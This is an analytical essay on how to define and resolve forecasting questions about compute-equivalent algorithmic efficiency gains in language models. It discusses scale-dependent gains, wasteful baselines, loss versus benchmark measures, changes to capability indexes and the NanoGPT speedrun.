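Choosing a performance level also means choosing a compute scale. The scale matters because some methods save a different proportion of compute in large runs than in small ones. Such gains are called scale-dependent.

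On the curves above, this happens when two methods have different exponents. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) and the new one's as C^(−0.055), and the two are equally good at 10^21 FLOP. If a developer trains the new method on C FLOP, its gain is

(C / 10^21)^(0.055/0.05 − 1) = (C / 10^21)^0.1

At 10^25 FLOP the gain is 10^0.4, or about 2.5x. At 10^19 it is 0.63x, so a researcher who tested the new method on a small run would conclude that it was worse than the old one. The gain would not reach 10x until 10^31 FLOP, a million times the compute of the 10^25 run. "The gain at 10^25" is slightly ambiguous, because the 2.5x figure assumes that the new method uses 10^25 FLOP. If the old method uses that much, the new one matches it with 2.3 times less compute.

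Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real innovations behave like this. An earlier study, led by Anson Ho, had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to know which ideas were responsible. They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original method. A newer way of normalising the signals between layers reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. These gains are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000.

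They then trained three families of models at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four components reverted to older versions, and LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformers, 0.089 for the retro ones and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM curve is flatter, so the Transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a loose loss target and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one.

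When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget for 2023, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352x gain. The rule published with Chinchilla for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text gave 3.7x, and everything else they counted gave 2.6x. These gains multiply to about 3,360x. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20x over the same period.

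Their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger while holding the curves to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The conclusion that the big gains depend on scale held in this test, but any particular multiple is very uncertain.

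Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, compares a developer whose compute budget grew from 2017 to 2025 with one whose budget stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The first developer's efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. The second's rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

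The choice of baseline can also make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only a few of many sub-networks work on each token, with exponentially growing compute. The efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases, while the gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, in which every part works on every token, stays at 2x. A question with a threshold of "ten times the efficiency of an LSTM" could therefore resolve yes because a developer added compute, which the question is supposed to exclude.

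The estimate of zero growth against a dense baseline assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2x gain at every scale. Forethought points to two later estimates, 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grows with compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggested why earlier comparisons may have been too low. For the same FLOP, dense and mixture-of-experts models need very different amounts of text, and the full difference in performance appears only when each gets its own best amount. If the later studies are right, growth against a dense baseline is positive too, but the general point about baselines holds either way.

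### A smaller test with a messier result

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tried to sort innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute. They trained copies of a small GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. A modified model that reached the unmodified model's final loss in half as many steps had a gain of 2.

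| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the gains in the first three rows compute-independent because they appear at both model sizes. The name fits poorly, though, because the combined gain almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The two attention methods, which simplify how the model relates each word to earlier ones, went from harmful at the smaller size to roughly neutral at the larger. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, although neither method was an improvement even at the larger size.

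The sparse-attention figure is also doubtful. At the larger size, the sparse-attention model finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition. The two sizes tested are close together, so the experiment shows that gains measured on small models can shift quickly, but it gives little idea of what they would be at 10^25 FLOP.

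### Measuring again every few months

If scale inflates old gains, estimates of yearly algorithmic progress may be too high for predicting what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the error is probably small in the figures AI companies use.

Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains its best model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget and estimate how much compute the old algorithms would need to match that smaller model. If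 they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. In another of Davidson's examples, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1x gain when researchers discover it and a 4x gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. A company that compares its latest model with one from before the discovery will report the 4x gain. If it measures every few months instead, both the old and new recipes will soon include mixture-of-experts, and most of the later growth in the gain will cancel out.

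The distortion shrinks quickly as the increase in compute gets smaller. With the earlier pair of exponents, the gain grows as C^0.1, so a thousandfold increase in compute doubles it and a threefold increase raises it by 12%. If compute triples every year and the company measures every quarter, scale adds about 3% to the gain each quarter.

Frequent measurement creates a problem for question writers. The company that measures every quarter and multiplies its results never credits mixture-of-experts with the full 4x, although its latest model uses a quarter of the compute that a dense model would need. Suppose a question asks for a fivefold gain over several years, and other ideas contribute 2x at every scale. A single comparison with the original method gives 8x, so the question resolves yes, but multiplying the quarterly measurements gives not much more than 2.2x, so it resolves no. Davidson's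 constant-compute figure is better for forecasting AI that improves itself without new chips, while the single comparison is better for explaining why today's models need so much less compute than old methods would.

The choice matters for more than one question. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model in which self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and human labour happened in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty over whether it happened, more than all the other parameters combined.

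### Wasteful baselines

A gain also looks large if the baseline wasted compute, as Johnson argued about GPT-4. Suppose one company reaches a benchmark score with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a week later a more careful competitor reaches it with 10^25. If a third company matches them with 2 × 10^24, the gain is 20x over the first company and 5x over the second, so a question about a 10x gain resolves yes or no depending on which company the resolver picks as the baseline.

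Estimates of catch-up efficiency are especially exposed to this. They measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and the first model to reach that capability sets the starting point. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averaged ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes gave a fall of about 60x a year, and the median gave 16x.

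These figures summarize results for individual scores, which ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The most extreme line started with Grok 3, which xAI had trained on a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, according to the available estimates. The result was this extreme even though nobody had invented a much better algorithm in that week.

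A critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Many people believe both developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic wanted two figures, one for catching up with models like these and one for catching up with the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models. When the analyst repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

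The critic then conceded that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that a drop from 60x to 44x is large for what was probably the effect of a single model, Grok 3. Both points seem right. Wasteful baselines inflated the average but don't explain most of it. Other causes include reasoning models that use more compute to answer each question, developers who tune their models to the benchmarks, and distillation. The median is a better guide when one model can move the average this much. The analyst's overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The two were closer than their argument suggests. When asked how far the compute needed to reach one specific score would fall within a year, the critic gave a central forecast of about 13x and the analyst gave 20x.

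The same problem can affect estimates for a single method. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7x to 11x. The upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. They acknowledge that the two models differ in other ways. If Meta also trained Llama inefficiently, part of the 11x comes from that inefficiency rather than from mixture-of-experts.

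Controlled experiments need a good baseline too. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the settings a leading 2017 study recommended, its loss was 6.5. When they left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the loss fell to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, that drop is very roughly equivalent to using eight times the compute. An experimenter who had followed the old recipe might have credited most of that gain to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues admit that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers, so an even better LSTM recipe could further shrink the gap between the two.

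A question can deal with much of this by defining the baseline as the least compute anyone had used to reach the target before a given date. This excludes famous but inefficient models. It doesn't help when the efficient developer keeps its compute secret, because the first model with a public compute figure then becomes the baseline.

### Ten times in one step, or in thirteen

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly discovers what he calls compute multipliers. Gains of about 1.2x are common, gains of about 2x are less so, and "every once in a while" a company finds one of about 10x. This is probably the most useful public remark on how rare tenfold gains are by somebody who can see the internal results. But it is only one sentence, and he lists no examples and doesn't say how often "every once in a while" is.

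Amodei's term covers more than the compute-equivalent gain. It includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, which may save time and money without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, a method that moves data around inside a chip more efficiently, cut Sanderson and colleagues' training time for the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its gain in FLOP was 1.0, meaning no saving. The difference can be even larger when gains are measured in money. Hernandez and Brown report that competitors cut the cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's level 184-fold in less than a year, partly through cheaper cloud computing and better use of chips, while the FLOP needed had fallen only tenfold in four years. A threshold of "10x cheaper" is therefore much easier to meet than "10x fewer FLOP".

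If a question lets small improvements add up, a tenfold gain needs no breakthrough. Four improvements of 2x, or thirteen of 1.2x, are enough if they multiply. But when Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the newer Transformer components, they got 3.55x, while changing all the components together gave only 1.33x. For the full step from LSTM to modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain 7.9x. They compare this to cars. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping the engine alone overstates how much engines have improved. If thirteen improvements of 1.2x overlapped as much as the changes from LSTM to modern Transformer did, they would give about 5x together.

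The evidence on overlap is mixed. The 1.33x comes from comparing fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the same bundle gave 2.7x, much closer to the product of the individual gains. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, three changes whose individual gains multiply to 3.65x gave 3.48x together. A resolver should not multiply published gains to decide whether a bundle passes 10x, because only a training run that combines all the changes can show that.

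A question could instead require a single method, but it's hard to define one, since a new architecture usually combines several changes that depend on one another. Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier, without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. The model didn't learn at all. The formula would therefore assign batch normalisation an infinite gain in that design, which is clearly too much credit. A workable rule might count everything that one paper or release introduces together as one method, provided both models in the comparison keep everything older. The Transformer would still count as a single method under this rule, which matches how most people think of it.

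A tenfold fall in a year may not be unusual, so the time window matters as much as the size of the fall. The table below shows how long an unchanged trend would take to produce a tenfold fall.

| Yearly fall in compute | Where the figure comes from | Time until the trend reaches 10x | Gain in an ordinary three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 53 months | 1.1x |
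| 4x | Amodei's guess for early 2025 | 20 months | 1.4x |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.0x |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8x |

"A 10x gain within three months" is 3.6 times the ordinary three-month gain even on the fastest trend in the table, and about seven times the ordinary gain on Amodei's trend.

Amodei used the same reasoning to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough. If costs fall about fourfold a year, and V3 was about two times behind the best American models of a year earlier on the scaling curve, then a training cost eight times lower than theirs would be "on trend". Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he was defending export controls on chips and discussing a competitor. The arithmetic is still a good check on any announcement, and it works only because it includes the size of the performance gap.

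A gain measured over a short window can also mislead. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, needed five times more compute than a rerun that surpassed it two or three months later. Annualised, that gain is far above every trend in the table, but it came from one group improving its own project, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing it with progress by a whole research field.

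### Gains that exist only on a curve

A new method often appears first in small experiments, where the trend in results suggests a gain at larger scale. Forecasting questions and bets differ on whether that projected gain counts before anyone has trained a large model. The Manifold question on sample-efficient pretraining accepts projections, while a bet such as Johnson's requires an actual model.

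Energy-based transformers are a good test case. An ordinary language model reads the context and computes its prediction in one pass. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network that takes both the context and a candidate prediction and outputs a number, the energy, which is low when the two fit well. The system starts from a random prediction, calculates which small change would lower the energy, makes that change and repeats. It can spend more steps on harder predictions.

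Gladstone and colleagues compared this with a strong standard Transformer and reported a scaling rate up to 35% higher across several measures, including data, parameters and FLOP. A higher scaling rate means that loss falls faster as the resource grows, so the claimed gain depends on scale. The 35% is the best result across these measures, and the figure for FLOP may be lower.

If the 35% increase were in the compute exponent, an old exponent of 0.05 would become 0.0675, and the gain would be (C / C₀)^0.35, where C₀ is the amount of compute at which the two methods perform equally well. The gain would therefore depend on C₀ as well as on the 35% figure. The new method's repeated adjustments take extra operations for every prediction, so it presumably performs worse than the old one at low compute. If C₀ is 10^21 FLOP, the gain at 10^25 is 25x, well past a tenfold threshold. If C₀ is 10^24,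 the gain is 2.2x. If C₀ is 10^26, the new method is still worse at 10^25, where it only matches what the old method would achieve with less than half the compute.

Leading companies regularly bet on such curves, using much better data than outsiders have. Davidson argued in an earlier exchange that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replied that "small" at a leading company can now mean dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to detect effects that would be invisible in a university experiment. So a company's internal projection over one or two orders of magnitude may deserve some trust, but a projection over five, like the one for LSTMs, can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction if the exponents are slightly off.

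A question that allows projections should therefore state the compute scale at which the gain must reach the threshold, and limit how far the curve may be extrapolated beyond the largest run. For example, a question about a 10x gain at 10^25 FLOP could require runs of both methods at 10^24 FLOP. Running the old method at that scale would cost as much as training a serious commercial model, and few developers would pay for it just to settle a forecast.

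## Deciding that two models perform equally well

A compute-equivalent gain compares the compute that two methods need for the same performance, so any error in judging whether performance is the same makes the gain wrong too. METR's survey left this judgment to a hypothetical panel of experts, but a forecasting question that someone has to resolve needs an actual measure. The usual candidates are pretraining loss, a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the value of the work a model does. These can give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are practically equal by pretraining loss, but a rough conversion of their scores on an index puts them about sixtyfold apart in compute.

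### Loss depends on the text and how a model splits it

Loss is the most precise of these measures. It shows small improvements, and developers can measure it before any later training begins. Much more loss data became public in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a standard metric for comparing developers and released OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

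Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The two scientists were discussing how to slow AI development, but a forecasting question that uses loss has most of the same problems.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but these figures don't show which model is better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

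Even when two models are tested on identical text, their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may split it differently. Developers often report loss per token, which depends on that split. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 1,300 tokens and another cuts it into 1,170, and the two models assign the whole passage the same probability. If the first model's loss is 1.00 per token, the second's is 1.11, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. With the flat scaling curve used earlier, a tenfold gain lowers the reducible loss by only about 11%, so a change of tokenizer could hide a tenfold gain or make one appear where there was none. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

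OpenAI may not have made such a correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published figures aren't adjusted for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

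Ord also objected to using code as the test text, because recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on this. It tested 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, adjusting for tokenizers. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and switching between them barely changed the main finding. Results on individual datasets agreed less well, so a forecasting question is safer using a mixture than a single dataset.

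Some new methods may have no comparable loss. Loss is based on the probability that a model gives to the text that actually comes next, and a model that generates text some other way may not produce such a probability. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can also have low perplexity on text that it predicts incorrectly, and that developers who use perplexity to choose between models can therefore select the wrong one.

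### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, which is the bigger problem. Kaplan made this point by comparing OpenAI's own losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

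| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Suppose a forecasting question is whether a model will match GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the compute, and performance is measured by loss. A model exactly like o3 would fail however little compute it used, because o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5, even though it scores 12 points more on the index. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be more capable.

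This makes loss suitable for a question about pretraining methods but not for one about AI training as a whole. Ivanov estimated how much a loss-based measure leaves out. Among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the index score at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open-weight models over the period. He acknowledges that it is unknown whether the same share holds for the leading companies' closed models.

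In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times faster, depending on how METR fitted the trend, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers: models differ in how well they use a long answer, and both indexes allow long answers, so scores can rise while the loss hardly changes, or the loss can fall while scores hardly change. Whatever the cause, a question about a sudden jump in early 2026 could resolve yes on OpenAI's loss and no on either index.

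Developers can also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model customers use. 机器之心 lists some of the ways Kaplan mentions, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. Kaplan was worried about companies that want to stay under a limit. In a forecasting question, the danger is that an artificially high loss for the older baseline model makes its successor look more efficient than it is.

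### Turning test scores into compute

Benchmarks measure the finished model, so they do register gains from later training. The difficulty is to turn a difference in scores into an amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

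score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, provided enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

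A second formula brings in training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The logarithm is the natural one. The number k is how much capability a developer gains by scaling up a fixed recipe, and b is how good the recipe is. If two recipes reach the same capability, the one with the higher b needs less compute, and the formula gives the ratio:

compute-equivalent gain = e^(change in b / k)

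Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Meta's Llama models work well for this because each generation came in several sizes. The first generation gives a k of 0.18. With that value, the b of the most capable models rose by 0.30 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5, every year. The other two generations give different estimates.

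| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly change in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2–10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1–10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7–50x) |

Because k divides the exponent, a modest change in k has a large effect. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. If k is 0.168, the average of the three generations, b rises by about 0.297 a year and the yearly fall is about 6x. They also assume that k is the same for every recipe and at every scale, which rules out the scale-dependent gains of the previous section. They say they lacked the data to test this assumption.

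They call b "algorithmic quality", but it covers more than algorithms. Models within a Llama generation share their training data as well as their methods, so anything that distinguishes one recipe from another ends up in b. In the hypothetical twelvefold saving, b would rise by 0.18 × log(12), or 0.45. Of that, 0.20 would come from cleaner data and about 0.12 each from distillation and the new method, but the index would show only the total. (Ho and colleagues removed distilled models before estimating the trend, so their own figures should be largely free of that part.)

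The formula can also be applied to GPT-4o and o3. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and the strongest setting of o3 at 2.51, a difference of 0.74. With the k from the first Llama, GPT-4o's recipe would need about 61 times as much compute (e^(0.74/0.18)) to match o3. Llama 2's k gives 40 times and Llama 3.1's gives nearly 480. These figures only indicate that the difference is large, because they extrapolate from a formula fitted to much smaller gaps and nobody has trained GPT-4o's recipe at anything like that scale. Measured by loss, the two models are almost equal, so there is almost no difference to convert into compute.

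Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale from the paper's. Comparing the scores of the same models suggests that one unit in the paper equals roughly 30 published points. On that conversion, a tenfold gain is about 12 points, and one point corresponds to about 20% more compute. The 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found at fixed perplexity would be a gain of about 3.6x a year, none of which would count in a question based on loss. Treating models within two points of each other as equal allows an error of about 1.4x in compute, which is tolerable for a tenfold threshold but too large for a twofold one.

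### Relying on one benchmark

A single benchmark is easier to understand than an index, and a resolver can often run it. But the S-shaped curve makes it a poor measure near either end. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a k of 0.18, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 1.25 times the compute, and a rise from 97% to 98% to about ten times. One more correct answer in a hundred on a saturated benchmark could therefore settle a question about a tenfold gain, and some benchmarks have wrong answer keys for more than one question in a hundred. A benchmark that is far too hard can't distinguish GPT-2 from its predecessor, because both score zero. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

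Leaked questions also distort comparisons in the middle of the curve. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 15% of all the questions from its training data. It gets those right and solves 60% of the rest, for a score of 66%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the extra six points look like a gain of about 4x in compute. A slope of 3 reduces the error to 1.6x, because the same difference in capability produces a bigger difference in score on a steeper benchmark. Using newer test material avoids leaks. Ivanov used only text that appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of all 19 models, and a question writer could do the same, as long as the old model can still be run on the new questions.

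A developer can also train for a type of test without seeing its questions. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing actual scores with the ones their index predicted. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. It is still a concern for a resolver, because a company that shifts its effort towards coding would appear more efficient on SWE-bench Verified without becoming more efficient overall.

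We can check how well one test stands in for general ability by comparing its scores with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. The combined index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average. The samples were small, but these results give little support for basing a forecasting question on one popular benchmark.

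Whether models appear to have become more efficient can depend entirely on the subject being tested. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* maps the best performance that thousands of public models reliably achieved at each compute budget. For most tasks this boundary stayed stable over time, which would mean little or no efficiency gain among the best models. Mathematical reasoning was the exception. If a question writer asks about efficiency "on benchmarks" without naming them, the resolver's choice of benchmarks may therefore determine the answer.

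### When the index itself changes

An index is harder to game than one test, but its maker can revise it while a question is open. Epoch AI switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian method, which starts from assumptions about how capable each model is likely to be and adjusts them based on the scores. Even if the method stays the same, new benchmarks and scores shift the estimates, so the number for an unchanged model can move.

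Stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves every score predicted by the original formula unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero is or how large a unit should be. Ho and colleagues therefore use one old benchmark, WinoGrande, as a fixed point, and warn that scores from different fits are hard to compare without one.

Suppose a question opens when its baseline model scores 150, and asks whether a new model can reach "a score of 150" with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI then revises the index, which moves the baseline to 153, and a new model using a tenth of the compute scores 151. The question resolves yes, but it would resolve no if the criteria had said "at least the baseline's score". The second wording is better because it compares two scores from the same fit. The ranking of the two models could still change between the new model's release and the deadline, so the criteria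 should also specify which date's fit to use.

Questions should also specify whose version of the index counts. In Anthropic's version, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at publicly available ones. A three-point lead corresponds to about 1.7x as much compute by the rough conversion above, and some of that lead may come from the difference in settings.

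Questions about a sudden change in pace need more caution than questions about a level. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration. When they applied it to real models, they found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before, slightly below their threshold of 2.

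### Judging the work instead of the score

Buyers of AI care about qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Suppose two models each process 90 of 100 invoices correctly. One flags 15 doubtful invoices for a clerk to check, while the other gives no warning of its mistakes, so the clerk has to check all 100. A benchmark of correct answers would rate the models equal, but an accounts department would pay more for the first. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are often unrealistic, cover only part of the economically useful work and lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A question writer could instead ask whether experienced users consider the new model's work at least as valuable as the old one's.

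This measure is also costly to fake. A developer can worsen its model's loss at no cost, as Kaplan points out, but it loses customers if the model does poor work.

Blind comparisons by judges are imprecise. If 400 comparisons between two models come out even, the margin of error is still about five percentage points either way, and that covers only chance, not the choice of tasks or judges. No standard curve links judged value to compute, so somebody would have to build one by training the old recipe at several sizes and asking the judges where the new model falls among them. If they place it between the models trained with three and ten times the old compute, the estimated gain is somewhere between three and ten times relative to the old budget, which is too wide a range to tell whether most thresholds were met.

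Value can also rise for reasons unrelated to training. A model is worth more to a buyer if it answers faster, costs less to run or comes in a more convenient product, even if its answers are no better. The judges should therefore see only the finished work, without the price or the waiting time. They should also assess both models in the same period, because otherwise they will hold the new model to standards that did not exist when the old one came out.

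### Better at code, worse at images

Two models are seldom equal at everything. An analysis by Greg Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that two dimensions explain most of the differences in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A single score for general capability does not measure the second dimension.

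Suppose an old model scores 70% on each of three tests, in coding, mathematics and image understanding. A new model uses a tenth of the compute and scores 80%, 72% and 58%, which also averages 70%. If the three tests are equally difficult and have a slope of 1, the index formula gives both models the same score, so the gain is 10x.

Suppose the index's maker splits the coding test into two similar tests. Ho and colleagues point out that such a split effectively doubles a test's weight, although the questions are the same. The new model's average rises to 72.5%, and the gain becomes about 20x. If the maker splits the image test instead, the average drops to 67% and the gain to 4.6x. Measured on each test alone, the gain is about 200x for coding, 17x for mathematics and 0.5x for images.

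Requiring the new model to match the old one on every test would be clear but too strict, since even an identical model will score slightly lower on some test because of noise. A compromise is to list the tests and their weights when the question opens, let the new model fall at most three points behind on any test, and calculate the gain from the combined score. The model in the example would fail because it drops 12 points on images, however well it codes. Forecasters who mainly want to know about coding should ask about a tenfold gain in coding, and the same model would resolve that question yes.

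## Excluding gains from better training data

The cleanest way to exclude gains from better training data is to train the old and new methods on the same data until they perform equally well, then compare how much compute each used. The Manifold question on sample efficiency left out this safeguard.

Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model because they don't have the dataset or the training recipe. The test takes minutes on small public models, and some people run it as a competition.

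### A race on fixed text

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The organisers (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*) let contestants change almost anything except the streams of tokens for training and testing. Loss varies a little between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target.

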